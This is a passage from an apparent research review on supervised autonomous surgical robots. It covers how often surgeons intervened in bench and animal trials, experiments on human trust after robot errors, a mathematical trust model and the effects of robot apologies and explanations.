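Researchers are now extending automation from suction to treatment. *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026) describes a supervised robot that finds an injury, suctions away the blood and then burns the injury closed. A surgeon willing to delegate suction might refuse to delegate the burning, because a burn in the wrong place is permanent. We therefore can't assume that Barragan and colleagues' low count of takeovers would hold for this robot.

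### Holding tissue while someone cuts

There is less evidence on retraction, and most of it is about whether the robot can do the job. In a 2015 experiment by Shamaei and colleagues, which Colan and colleagues summarise, people finished faster when the robot pulled the tissue automatically than when they controlled everything themselves. Most of the cuts stayed within 5 mm of the intended line. That may be accurate enough on a practice pad, but 5 mm is a large error near the main bile duct.

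Strohmeyer and colleagues (2024) built a robot that adjusts its pull as the user cuts, without knowing in advance how stretchy the material is. It worked in 25 tests on silicone. In another experiment in the review, Liu and colleagues' robot held tissue taut about as well as a human assistant across several sizes and materials. This comparison is more useful because retracting tissue is usually the assistant's job. It is unclear from the review's summaries whether users in any of these experiments could refuse the robot's help.

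In a computer simulation by Scheikl and colleagues (2021), a person and software divided the work. When the person held the tissue and the software controlled the cautery tool, which cuts or seals with heat, the teams always succeeded and had fewer collisions. People also found the cautery tool about twice as demanding to control as the grippers.

These results suggest delegating the cutting tool rather than retraction, the reverse of the order that Yang, Kang and colleagues expected in the abdomen. The two differ because the simulation rewarded finishing the task, whereas a surgeon must also consider how a single mistake would harm the patient. The subtask people most want help with may also be the riskiest to delegate.

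### Shared control in suturing

In shared control, the person keeps moving the instruments and the software adjusts the movement. The person delegates less than under supervised autonomy, because the robot performs no part of the stitch alone. Colan and colleagues excluded 14 studies for this reason, so their review covers little of the work on shared control.

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing*, divide a stitch into four gestures: positioning the needle, pushing it through, pulling it out and passing it back to the first gripper. Software recognises the gesture from the user's movements and chooses a target for the instrument. It also predicts where the user's hand is heading, and combines the two:

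target = λ × software's target + (1 − λ) × user's predicted target

The number λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1 and represents the system's confidence. Suppose the software's target for the needle is 10 mm along the wound and the user is heading for 15 mm. If λ is 0.8, the robot aims for 11 mm. If λ is 0, it follows the user completely. The software adjusts the user's movement only in some directions. For example, while the user pushes the needle through, it resists sliding along the wound, which could tear the tissue, but leaves the other directions free. If it doesn't recognise the gesture, it sets λ to 0.

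The system calculates λ, its confidence, from two running totals. α rises whenever the camera detects the tracking markers on the robot or the practice tissue, and β rises whenever it detects neither, so λ = α / (α + β). The system's confidence therefore depends on how often the markers are visible, not on whether it has chosen the right target. This is a weakness because the software recognised only about two thirds of gestures correctly during the experiment. If it misread a gesture while the markers were in clear view, it could guide the needle to the wrong place with high confidence.

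Despite this, all nine participants were faster with the assistant's help. Seven were novices with no medical background, one was a fifth-year medical student and one was a neurosurgeon. None had used a surgical robot before, and each trained for eight 20-minute sessions. The average time for four stitches fell from 892 to 653 seconds for the novices, from 859 to 725 for the student, and from 1,162 to 874 for the neurosurgeon. The needle's average deviation from the correct angle fell from 29 to 7 degrees for the novices and from 34 to 2 degrees for the neurosurgeon. The novices also reported less effort.

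The conditions favoured the software. Hu and colleagues deliberately gave users a flat picture and a 50-millisecond delay, to emphasise how much more the robot could sense than the person. A surgeon at a modern console sees in three dimensions and would probably have gained less from the assistance. Users could also press a pedal to have the robot turn the needle to the correct angle, which may explain much of the improvement in needle angle. Each press delegated a small part of the stitch to the robot, but Hu and colleagues don't report how often users pressed the pedal.

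Other researchers have automated a single awkward step of suturing without having the robot choose where stitches go. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* (Knudsen, Ghaffar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that guides the surgeon through looping the thread during an operation on the windpipe and gullet of newborn babies. Surgeons who used it found the step less physically demanding and finished it sooner. In an experiment by Watanabe and colleagues (2018) that Colan and colleagues cite, a robot that automatically passed the needle reduced suturing time by 20%.

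### Could users refuse, and did they?

| Experiment | Participants | How users could refuse or limit the automation | How often they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SCAN*, mixed mode | 12 people without medical training | Move the camera by hand instead of triggering it | Not reported |
| Da Col and colleagues | 10 urologists, including 3 residents | Stop the camera with a pedal | Not reported |
| *Evaluation of a Voice-Enabled Autonomous Camera Control System* | 19 novices, 1 robotic surgeon | Redirect the camera by voice | Not reported |
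| Barragan and colleagues | 10 users | Take back the suction tool with a pedal | 0.8 times each on average |
| Hu and colleagues | 7 novices, 1 medical student, 1 neurosurgeon | Steer against the guidance, or not press the needle-turning pedal | Not reported |

Even a full set of counts would need careful interpretation. Da Col and colleagues asked their urologists to stop the automatic camera only if it gave them a poor view. That instruction makes sense in a test of the camera, but it meant that surgeons who preferred to work by hand were supposed to leave the automatic camera on. One of the investigators also worked beside the surgeons as their assistant, and people tend to be polite about a machine when its makers are present.

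These experiments measure usability well. In most of them, the same people worked with and without the automation, so differences in skill between participants matter less, and a consistent saving of time or effort is fairly convincing even in a small group. The experiments also show which mode people prefer after an hour or two of use.

These bench experiments can't show whether a surgeon would rely on the robot when a patient could be hurt, or even whether reliance would be higher or lower than on the bench. Fear of a leaking bowel might make surgeons take over at the first odd movement, or fatigue might make them leave the robot alone when they should step in. Other researchers have used camera robots on patients or made robots fail on purpose to see how trust changes, but the experiments described here did neither. Surgeons also couldn't rely on evidence about results. Battaglia, Boehm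 and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery*, found no study of how a robot's level of autonomy affects patient outcomes.

Bad results on the bench may be more informative than good ones. If the attendings found the automatic camera awkward when working on a piece of pig bowel, they are unlikely to choose it for a patient without more practice or a better camera. The residents' score of 91 is much weaker evidence that they would choose it for a patient, because they had no patient to worry about when they gave it.

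Reliance would be easy to measure, at least in bench experiments. Pedal presses can be logged, and the voice experiment saved every spoken command along with the video. Researchers could match each correction to the camera view at that moment to find out whether people stepped in when the view was poor or merely when it was unfamiliar.

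## Experiments on trust after a robot's error

Researchers can measure how trust falls and recovers by making a robot fail on purpose and asking people to rate their trust before and afterwards. No one seems to have published such an experiment with surgeons, trainees or medical students working with a surgical robot. The evidence comes almost entirely from students and members of the public who used other machines for jobs such as moving blocks or checking boxes. When something went wrong, they lost at most some points or a small bonus.

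### The nearest surgical experiments

Luz, Mueller and colleagues (2010), in *Automation in Surgery*, had 14 advanced medical students and newly qualified doctors drill into the bone behind the ear of an artificial skull. Each operated once unaided and once with a system that tracked the drill and stopped it near nerves, large veins and other structures it must not touch. The participants still did all the drilling, but the system could stop the drill against their wishes.

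Nobody injured any of these structures with the system, whereas three of the 14 manual operations damaged a large vein. This difference could be due to chance, but an experienced surgeon who examined the drilled bone without knowing which method was used also expected fewer complications from the assisted operations. However, participants needed 100 minutes with the system and 64 by hand, and they rated their frustration at 15 with the system and 6.4 by hand, on a scale from 0 to 21. The researchers noticed that the drill often stopped for reasons unrelated to safety, for example because the camera could no longer detect the instrument. Participants had to look up from the microscope and check a screen to find out why it had stopped.

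These needless stops were real, unplanned errors. Luz and colleagues didn't measure trust, and a frustrated user may still trust the system to protect a nerve. But the experiment suggests that a robot can greatly irritate its users without hurting anyone.

Desir, Gopal and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Malfunction Checklist*, studied participants closer to practising surgeons. They gave 31 surgical residents and attendings simulated faults on a da Vinci robot, and those with a checklist fixed the third fault 43% faster than those without one. This result measures speed, though a quick fix might also limit the loss of trust. The da Vinci is also teleoperated, and a jammed robot arm is a different problem from an autonomous robot sewing a stitch in the wrong place.

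### How far trust falls

Outside surgery, a single error can undo much of the trust a robot has gained by performing well. In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (Roesler, 2023), 51 people solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with an industrial robot arm. The puzzle involves moving a stack of four disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The robot pointed to each disk and then to its destination peg. The participant moved the disk, compared the robot's instruction with a printed solution, and pressed an emergency button if the instruction was wrong.

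After three faultless puzzles, average trust was 85 out of 100. After one wrong instruction, it fell to 64, and the robot's perceived reliability fell from 94 to 66. Participants had seen at least 45 correct instructions before the wrong one, since three puzzles take at least that many moves. The drop in perceived reliability looks out of proportion to a single error, even though a rating of 66 doesn't mean that people expected a third of the instructions to be wrong.

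Roesler also tested whether people forgive an understandable mistake more easily. For some participants, the robot suggested a wrong but legal move, which a person could easily have made. For others, it suggested putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which breaks the basic rule of the puzzle. The fall in overall trust didn't differ significantly between the two groups, but people rated the robot's purpose, meaning its apparent intentions, a little higher after the legal move (3.38 versus 3.05 out of 4).

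This is weak evidence either way. The two groups were about equally likely to say they could have made the mistake themselves, so the "incomprehensible" error may not have seemed any stranger than the other one. The experiment also had fewer participants than Roesler planned. We still don't know whether surgeons would more readily forgive a stitch a millimetre out of line than one through the wrong piece of bowel.

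Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust at much shorter intervals. They gave 75 young adults a 40-round memory test. In each round, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, got a recommendation from a computer aid, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

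| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice lowered trust roughly three times as much as good advice raised it. Trust also fell more when people followed the bad advice and got the answer wrong (5.0 points) than when they ignored it and got the answer right (3.7 points), although the aid had made the same mistake in both cases.

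If surgeons react the same way, a surgeon who catches nearly every misplaced stitch may trust the robot more than its error rate justifies, because few of its errors lead to bad outcomes. But the finding may not apply to surgeons, since it comes from a memory test in which the computer aid performed no physical actions and the participants had very little to lose.

### Errors that the user can correct

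The closest match to supervised autonomy outside surgery is a gripper worn on the arm. *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* (Chang, Torres and Stuart, 2025) tested it with nine people at the University of California, Berkeley. On a voice command, a motor closed the gripper around a foam block, and the wearer moved the block to another platform. If the gripper didn't close far enough, the wearer could finish closing it by bending the wrist.

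Participants believed that the gripper responded to their voice, but a researcher was controlling it with buttons. Each person moved 81 blocks. In the middle 27 grasps, the motor stopped too early 12 times, after 20% to 60% of the movement needed. Participants usually completed the grasp anyway. They dropped an average of one block or fewer per set of nine, which was not significantly more than before the errors began. They also took about as long and reported about the same workload.

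Trust still fell significantly. When the errors stopped, it returned to about its earlier level, and participants went back to keeping their wrists still while the motor did the work. But they still applied force to the handle more quickly after each grasp than they had before the errors. Chang and colleagues think this could be an effect of learning, but it might also mean that people stayed on guard after their trust ratings had recovered.

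The experiment had nine participants, so it could easily have missed a lasting loss of trust. The researchers had also shown everyone the error and how to correct it beforehand, and told them that the prototype might malfunction. A surgeon with similar training might recover trust as quickly as the participants did after correcting a robot's loose grip on the bowel. The comparison does not hold for a wrong cut, which a surgeon cannot correct with a wrist movement.

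Errors don't always reduce trust, and lost trust doesn't always return even when the user can cope with the errors. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), robots made errors while bathing and feeding people. Younger adults trusted the robots less after the first errors. Their trust in the bathing robot recovered even though the errors continued, but their trust in the feeding robot didn't. Older adults' trust in the feeding robot didn't change significantly, and they tended to judge it on things unrelated to its performance. These participants were in something like a patient's position, so the results may apply more to patients than to surgeons.

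In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell during a block of work without errors and then rose after the robot failed. Perhaps people were still getting used to the robot. Several other experiments found that trust dropped after an error, but this exception is a reason not to assume that it always does.

A robot's errors can also make people less helpful to it. Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, had 54 people play a computer game in which they moved boxes with a virtual robot. Compared with players whose robot worked properly, those whose robot failed in the second game trusted it less, liked it less and became less reliable partners. This could matter in an operating room, because a robot that sews may need the surgeon to hold the tissue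 in a good position and will make more errors if the surgeon stops doing so.

### A model of loss and recovery

Guo and Yang built a mathematical model that predicts a person's trust after each success or failure. As Yang and colleagues explain in their paper on the memory test, the model assumes that trust at any time follows a Beta distribution, which is a probability curve confined to values between 0 and 1. Two numbers determine the curve. The first, *a*, represents the person's good experience with the robot, and the second, *b*, represents the bad. The average of the curve is the expected trust:

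expected trust = a / (a + b)

After a success, *a* increases by a fixed weight. After a failure, *b* increases by another weight, which can be larger. Hu and colleagues' suturing assistant uses the same rules to calculate its confidence in its cameras.

Suppose a surgeon starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2 (these numbers and the weights below are invented). Expected trust is 8/10, or 0.80. The robot then misplaces a stitch. This surgeon gives failures a weight of 3, so *b* rises to 5 and trust falls to 8/13, or about 0.62. If each good stitch has a weight of 1, the surgeon has to see 12 of them before trust returns to 20/25, or 0.80.

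The number 12 comes from a general rule. To restore trust to its old level *T*, the good experience has to grow in the same proportion as the bad:

successes needed = (failure weight / success weight) × T / (1 − T)

With the same weights, a surgeon whose trust was 0.50 needs 3 good stitches to return to that level, while one whose trust was 0.90 needs 27, so high trust takes longer to rebuild. Long experience makes the drop smaller but doesn't shorten the recovery. If the surgeon had started with *a* = 80 and *b* = 20, the bad stitch would have lowered trust only to 0.78, but returning to 0.80 would still take 12 good stitches.

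The model also predicts where trust ends up after many stitches. If the robot succeeds with probability *p*, trust settles near

p × success weight / (p × success weight + (1 − p) × failure weight)

The surgeon in the example ends up with trust of about 0.86 in a robot that places 95% of stitches correctly, and 0.57 in one that places 80% correctly. If we read trust as the expected chance of a good stitch, this surgeon underrates both robots, and only a surgeon who weighted successes and failures equally would end up with calibrated trust.

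The evidence for a failure weight of 3 is mixed. The invented drop of 18 points is close to the 20 points in Roesler's puzzle experiment, but the memory test suggests a much lower weight. By the end of that test, average trust in the three groups was 57, 74 and 82. When trust is around 70 out of 100, it has more room to fall than to rise, so in the model, a failure moves it about 2.3 times as far as a success even if both have the same weight. The drops in the memory test were about 2.6 to 3.1 times the size of the rises. On this rough calculation from group averages, a failure weighed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as a success. Much of the apparent harshness towards machines that fail could come from starting with high trust.

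The model leaves out factors that would matter to a surgeon. It does not account for severity, so a slightly loose stitch and a torn artery each count as one failure. Nor does it account for whether the surgeon caught the error in time, although the memory test showed that the outcome affects trust. The order of events does not affect the result either, so five failures in a row this morning count the same as five scattered over the past year.

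The model also uses a single level of trust for all conditions, so a failure when blood covers the tissue lowers trust in the robot on clean tissue too. A better version would keep separate values of *a* and *b* for each subtask and condition, but a surgeon would then need many more stitches to learn them all.

### What explanations, apologies and promises achieve

Researchers call attempts to restore trust after an error "trust repair". The most detailed comparison of such attempts is *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), which used an online game about delivering medicine in a hospital. In each of 60 rounds, participants either sent a robot to make the delivery by itself or steered it by hand. When working by itself, the robot succeeded three times out of four. After a failure, it displayed one of four kinds of message.

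The researchers analysed the choices of 16 people with a model in which trust is either high or low and can switch after each round. The table gives the estimated chances that high trust stayed high after a failure and that low trust became high.

| What happened | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then a denial that the robot had made a mistake | 88% | 0% |
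| Failure, then a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then a long explanation that included the remedy | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then an apology and a promise | 67% | 4% |
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |

The most effective message for people who had already lost trust was a long explanation, for example that a smudge on the camera had caused the error and that staff had cleaned the lens. It was only half as effective as a successful delivery. Denial was best at preventing a loss of trust, but Mangalindan and colleagues advise against it when the robot was at fault.

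These percentages are estimates from very few people, and every failure came with a message, so we can't tell whether any of the messages worked better than silence. It's also unclear whether restoring trust should count as success, because the scoring favored steering by hand. A delivery by hand always earned 30 points, while sending the robot earned 50 if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed, for an average of 12.5. A message that restored people's trust therefore encouraged them to make the choice that earned fewer delivery points on average.

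An apology seems to change how people feel about a robot more than what they think it can do. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 30 people built a small wall of foam bricks while a four-legged robot fetched supplies. When the robot failed, it showed a sad face, played a spoken apology and asked for a second chance. Average trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 after the failure and rose to 65.6 after the apology, a recovery of 44% of the lost trust. The recovery was 38% in a second task, in which the robot counted bricks. Most of the recovery was in ratings of the robot's interaction and communication, while ratings of its competence recovered only in part.

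The effect of a robot's apology may depend on whether people think the robot can have feelings. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 400 people checked the boxes that a virtual warehouse robot picked. In most groups, the robot picked the wrong box three times out of ten, and then apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent. Apologies and denials worked better on participants who thought the robot could have feelings, but the study found no such link for promises. An apology would probably do little to restore the trust of a surgeon who thinks of the robot as a tool.

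In *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, Glawe, Kremer and colleagues (2025) describe a virtual-reality experiment with 39 people and an industrial robot. They found that open communication about a failure and the next steps partly restored trust. This fits the result for long explanations in the delivery game. Together, the two results suggest that an explanation should include what will happen next as well as what went wrong.

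A surgical robot's explanation of an error also has to be true and help the surgeon decide about the next stitch. If the robot reports "Blood hid the edge of the tissue", the surgeon knows to clear the blood before handing over again. "I'm sorry, it won't happen again" gives the surgeon no useful information and is probably false if the software is unchanged. Esterwood and Robert warn that an effective repair message can lead people to trust a robot that can't do any better. If the error revealed a real weakness, trust should stay lower for that kind of stitch.

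Good performance is probably the best way to restore trust, but the surgeon has to let the robot work. In the delivery game, people with low trust never regained it in a round when they steered by hand, and those with high trust usually lost it (86%). That figure is high partly because people steer by hand when they have stopped trusting the robot. Still, a surgeon who sews every stitch after one robot error gets no new evidence that the robot can do it well.

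The subtask also affects how soon a surgeon can see the robot succeed repeatedly after an error. A robot that sews a whole bowel join might complete 12 good stitches in the same operation. If it clips a duct once per operation, 12 successes take 12 operations, and the surgeon may have stopped using it long before then. A hospital could let surgeons watch the robot on a practice model after an error, which wouldn't put a patient at risk but would only rebuild trust in how the robot handles practice models.

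### How surgery might change the drop

Worse errors seem to damage trust more. Glawe and colleagues found this in virtual reality, and in the memory test people lost more trust when bad advice led to a wrong answer. Irreversible injury to a patient would plausibly have a much bigger effect. If cutting the main bile duct had a failure weight of 30 instead of 3, trust in the example would fall from 0.80 to 0.20 and would take 120 successes to recover. Many surgeons would never delegate that step again, and their refusal would be hard to call irrational.

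None of these experiments included a delay between the error and the harm, but in surgery a faulty stitch may not leak until later. The stitch seems successful at first, so the surgeon's trust rises when it should fall. When the leak appears, the surgeon may not know which stitch failed or whether the robot caused the leak. Trust could therefore fall too little after a hidden error, and too much after a leak that had another cause.

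A robot that stops and asks for help before it makes a mistake may lose less trust than one that fails. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), people did a second task while supervising a robot that collected objects. Their average trust was 7.37 after a success, 7.03 after the robot asked for help and 6.6 after a failure. But the robot seems to have asked for help mostly in difficult rounds, and in those rounds trust was only 0.3 points higher after a request for help than after a failure. *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021) cites earlier work in which warning people before performance dropped kept their trust from falling.

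In surgery, a warning would also give the surgeon time to prevent the harm, which should protect trust further. But a surgeon who gets too many warnings, such as ten needless requests for help in an hour, might switch the robot off. Luz and colleagues' participants became frustrated with a drill that kept stopping for no visible reason, so a warning should show its cause on the same screen as the operation.

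**Expertise.** The memory test weakly suggests that skilled people lose more trust when a machine errs. When the aid was wrong and the round ended badly, participants lost 5.0 points of trust if their own first choice had been right and 4.2 if it had been wrong, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). A surgeon who could easily have placed the stitch properly may likewise resent the robot's mistake more than a trainee would.

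Expertise could also reduce the drop in trust. An experienced surgeon can tell that an uneven stitch will hold, while a student may see only that it looks different from the textbook. The surgeon will also notice dangerous errors that the student misses. Experts' trust would therefore probably fall more after serious errors and less after trivial ones, making it better calibrated, but nobody seems to have tested this with a surgical robot.

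Surgeons who expect to be blamed for a robot's error may give the error more weight, so their trust could fall further than a student's does after losing 100 points in a game. Fear of blame may also make surgeons stop using the robot without lowering their trust in it, so a study would have to record both trust and use.

Trust after an error may also depend on whom people blame. Naderi and colleagues cite an experiment on simulated construction work in which people who blamed themselves for a failure kept more trust in the robot than people who blamed the robot. A supervising surgeon who misses a bad stitch may think "I should have stopped it" and trust the robot as much as before. That would be sensible only if the surgeon watches the next stitches more closely, because the robot is still just as likely to misplace them.

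## How often humans stepped in during trials and real operations

Robots have sewn, clipped and cut animal tissue largely by themselves, and some of the engineers who built them have counted how often a person had to step in. Unlike surveys, these counts record what people did. But people intervene for many reasons besides distrust, and the published percentages leave out much of the routine human work around the robot. The supervisors also seem to have been mostly the robots' developers, not independent surgeons.

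### Correcting a robot that sews bowel

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) joins two cut ends of bowel with a motorised tool that drives a curved needle. In 2016 its developers tested it in open surgery, on bowel in the laboratory and in an anaesthetised pig. Strickland, in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*, reported that the researchers helped in about 40% of trials, for example by holding the thread, and that STAR worked alone in the rest.

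The 40% probably refers to stitches, not whole operations. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, a later paper from the same project, write that STAR completed 57.8% of its stitches in the earlier work without adjustment, which leaves 42.2% that needed it. The difference is important to a surgeon who hopes to leave the robot alone. If each stitch succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

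chance of a join with no corrections = pⁿ

where *n* is the number of stitches. With 20 stitches and *p* = 0.578, this is about 1 in 58,000. Bad stitches probably cluster in difficult operations, which would make an untouched join more likely than that, but it would still be rare.

The 40% figure doesn't include all the work people did. Blake Hannaford, a surgical robotics expert outside the project, pointed out to Strickland that humans had placed the fluorescent tags STAR used to track the bowel. He also noted that surgeons often join bowel with staplers, which take seconds. A surgeon who trusts STAR could therefore still choose a stapler because it is faster.

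Saeidi and colleagues then adapted STAR to keyhole surgery, where the bowel moves with each breath and the tool must work through a small opening. The robot waits for the pause between breaths, builds a three-dimensional picture of the bowel and proposes two sets of stitch positions. The operator chooses one. For each stitch, STAR moves to the planned position, drives the needle, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight. It then takes another picture, and proposes a new plan if the bowel has shifted by more than 3 mm. If a stitch misses, or catches only one of the two layers, the operator adjusts the tool's position on a screen and has the robot repeat the stitch.

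In live pigs, the operator also fine-tuned the tool's position before the first stitch and approved each firing of the needle. STAR placed 86 stitches in four pigs, 57 of them (66%) correctly on the first attempt. The operator made manual adjustments for the other 29. A surgeon sewed the join in a fifth pig by hand for comparison.

| Animal | Stitches | Needle repositioned | Right first time | Pressure the join withstood a week later |
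|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig 1, STAR | 24 | 4 | 83% | 0.23 psi |
| Pig 2, STAR | 17 | 7 | 59% | 0.12 psi |
| Pig 3, STAR | 24 | 11 | 54% | 1.2 psi (limit of the test) |
| Pig 4, STAR | 21 | 7 | 67% | 1.2 psi (limit of the test) |
| Pig 5, surgeon | 21 | 9 | 57% | 1.2 psi (limit of the test) |

The corrections moved the tool by 3.9 mm on average, more than the 3 mm planned between stitches, and by 8.2 mm at most. Nearly half (14 of 29) were at the corners of the join, which are hard to reach. The researchers also blamed swollen tissue that didn't fit in the tool's jaw, leaks of the gas that inflates the abdomen, bending of the tool, and differences in the animals' size. None of these reasons concerns whether the operator felt comfortable with the robot.

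A low number of corrections didn't guarantee a good join. Pig 1 needed the fewest, but its join leaked at 0.23 psi, while the join in pig 3, which needed the most, held up to the limit of the test. Four pigs are far too few to establish a pattern. The operator may have missed some poor stitches in pig 1, or the extra attention in pig 3 may have improved the join, and the number of interventions alone can't rule out either explanation.

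Surgeons also correct their own needle placement, but nobody records those corrections as interventions, so it would be unfair to compare the robot's 34% correction rate with zero. The surgeon repositioned the needle for 43% of stitches, although with only 21 stitches the difference could easily be due to chance. On plastic bowel, where Saeidi and colleagues had more data, STAR needed 20 corrections in 118 stitches (0.17 per stitch). Four surgeons sewing the same material pulled the needle back out and tried again 1.03 times per stitch with hand-held keyhole instruments and 0.44 times with a teleoperated da Vinci.

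Pescio and colleagues conclude from studies in live animals that robots can suture delicate tissue reliably if the software for perception, planning and safety works closely together. The pig trial supports this only if a robot still counts as reliable when a person corrects a third of its stitches. Saeidi and colleagues compare the 57.8% of stitches that needed no correction in the earlier work with the 83% that STAR achieved on plastic. In live pigs, STAR reached only 66%, although keyhole surgery was a harder test than the earlier open surgery.

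STAR closed its jaw around the tissue at the end of one breath and fired the needle at the end of the next. At 14 breaths a minute, the rate in the plastic-bowel tests, the operator had about four seconds to check that both layers were in the jaw. The needle then went through in half a second, too fast for anyone to react. The operator's approval before each firing was therefore a much better safeguard than a stop button during firing would have been.

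The STAR operations also took longer, averaging 62 minutes compared with 26 for the surgeon. Supervision accounted for about 10 of the 62 minutes and planning for 8.5. Some of the remaining difference came from speed limits that the researchers set to protect the animals.

### A robot that requests help with doubtful stitches

STAR's developers have also tried having the robot determine when a person should step in. *Autonomous System for Vaginal Cuff Closure via Model-Based Planning and Markerless Tracking* (Kam, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from 2021 that predicts whether each planned stitch will succeed. If the method predicts success, STAR sews by itself. Otherwise it prompts the operator to adjust the tool's position first. The researchers tested the method on synthetic models of the vaginal cuff, the opening that surgeons sew closed after removing the womb.

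STAR placed 85.4% of stitches correctly when it sewed alone and 98.1% with 25% human intervention. Singh (2022), in *Roadmap to Autonomous Surgery*, misreports the first figure as 94.74%, which is how accurately STAR predicted whether a stitch would succeed without help. Human help therefore added about 13 percentage points, not the 3 implied by Singh's figures, and cut the failure rate from 14.6% to 1.9%.

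About half of the operator's adjustments may have been unnecessary. The operator adjusted 13 of 52 stitches. If the robot's success rate without help was 85.4%, about 8 of the 52 would have failed. With help, its accuracy was 98.1%, which implies that 1 failed, so the 13 adjustments prevented about 7 failures. This estimate is rough, partly because the 85.4% may come from a different set of stitches. Kam and colleagues later counted all 13 as failed placements, which probably makes the robot look worse than it was.

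A surgeon might accept a few unnecessary requests, because each takes only a little time. It is more dangerous for the robot to predict that a stitch will succeed when it then fails. STAR's predictions were wrong about once in 19 stitches, but this figure combines both kinds of error. To know whether it is safe to look away between requests, a surgeon would need the rate of unannounced failures alone.

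The 25% intervention rate is also a poor measure of human trust, because the robot's software determined when the person stepped in. If the developers had set a stricter standard for sewing alone, the robot would have requested help more often, even with the same operator. To measure reliance, they would have had to record whether the operator also interrupted stitches that STAR predicted it would place correctly.

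*A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)* (2018) had already applied confidence-based shared control to cutting, with blood hiding part of the pattern the robot had to cut. Blood is a good test of such a system because it obscures the camera's view just when a mistake is more likely. However, a robot would have to request help before the blade closes.

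In 2023 Kam and colleagues reduced the need for human help with new software that tilts the suturing tool to avoid hitting the tissue. The older version planned only the tool's position. The share of stitches that needed no manual repositioning rose from 75% to 97.7%. In four closures, the operator repositioned the tool once, when the edge of the tissue had folded over and the needle couldn't reach the right place.

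Operators corrected STAR less often because it missed less often, so the drop from 25% to about 2% need not reflect any change in how much they trusted it. The test was also easy, with synthetic tissue held still in a ring, and the researchers expected their camera to have difficulty with anything as thin as small bowel.

### Human work that the percentages leave out

In Kam and colleagues' study, the operator had to approve three steps in every stitch: moving to the tissue, firing the needle and pulling the thread tight. There was one correction, a rate of 2.3%, which implies 43 or 44 stitches and about 130 approvals. The percentage of "autonomous" stitches is accurate by the researchers' definition, but a surgeon supervising the robot would have been busy throughout.

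In *Autonomous Robotic System with Optical Coherence Tomography Guidance for Vascular Anastomosis* (2024), Haworth, Biswas and colleagues describe a smaller version of STAR that they built to join blood vessels. In tests on five pig arteries outside the body, each about 5 mm wide, the robot placed 90% of stitches without human intervention. It scans for the edge of the vessel with a light sensor on its tool, and if it can't find the edge in three attempts, the user has to position the tool. It also compares pictures from before and after each stitch, and if it detects a miss, the user chooses whether it tries again.

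A person still had to load the vessels, pull the thread through and cut it after each stitch, and a graduate student tied the knots. The robot arm also lost its connection five times during the study, and someone had to reconnect it each time. After subtracting these delays, the researchers found that the robot took 353 seconds per stitch, compared with an average of 141 for three surgeons.

Surgeons may worry more about the lost connections than about the 10% of stitches that needed help. A missed stitch requires a second attempt, but if an arm stops responding while an artery is clamped, the surgeon has to wait or finish by hand, and tissue beyond the clamp may be getting no blood in the meantime.

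### Eight gallbladders without an intervention

When removing a gallbladder, the surgeon clips and then cuts the duct that drains it and the artery that supplies it. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a robot on this part of the operation using eight pig gallbladders outside the body. It succeeded on all eight without human intervention. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the task has 17 steps, such as grabbing the gallbladder or placing a second clip on the duct or artery, so the robot completed 136 steps in total.

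SRT-H runs on a da Vinci robot and consists of two AI models. Every three seconds, a planning model uses the latest camera images to produce the next task, a possible correction, and a flag for which of the two the robot should follow. Corrections are short phrases such as "move the right gripper away from me". A movement model then turns the chosen instruction into about two seconds of arm movement.

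To teach the robot to recover from mistakes, the developers had people deliberately put it into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrate how to continue (*SRT-H* project page, 2025). *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset on the same part of the operation, contains over 18,000 demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladders, including both recoveries and clean performances.

The robot made mistakes in the experiments but corrected them itself. Videos on the project page show it missing a grasp, overshooting with the clip applier, and aiming the applier at both tubes instead of one. The planning model chose the right one of 18 correction types only 70% of the time. That accuracy can be good enough when the error is a badly placed gripper, because the model reassesses the situation every three seconds, but not when the error is a cut through the wrong tube.

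The number of interventions also depends on how long supervisors are willing to wait. With a specimen on a bench, they could wait to see whether the robot would correct itself. A surgeon who saw a clip applier heading for both tubes in a patient might well have pressed stop, which would have counted as an intervention even if the robot was about to correct itself. The same robot could therefore have a perfect record in the laboratory and a much worse one in a hospital.

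Eight specimens are also a small sample. If the robot fails in a fraction *f* of operations, the chance of eight successes in a row is

(1 − f)⁸

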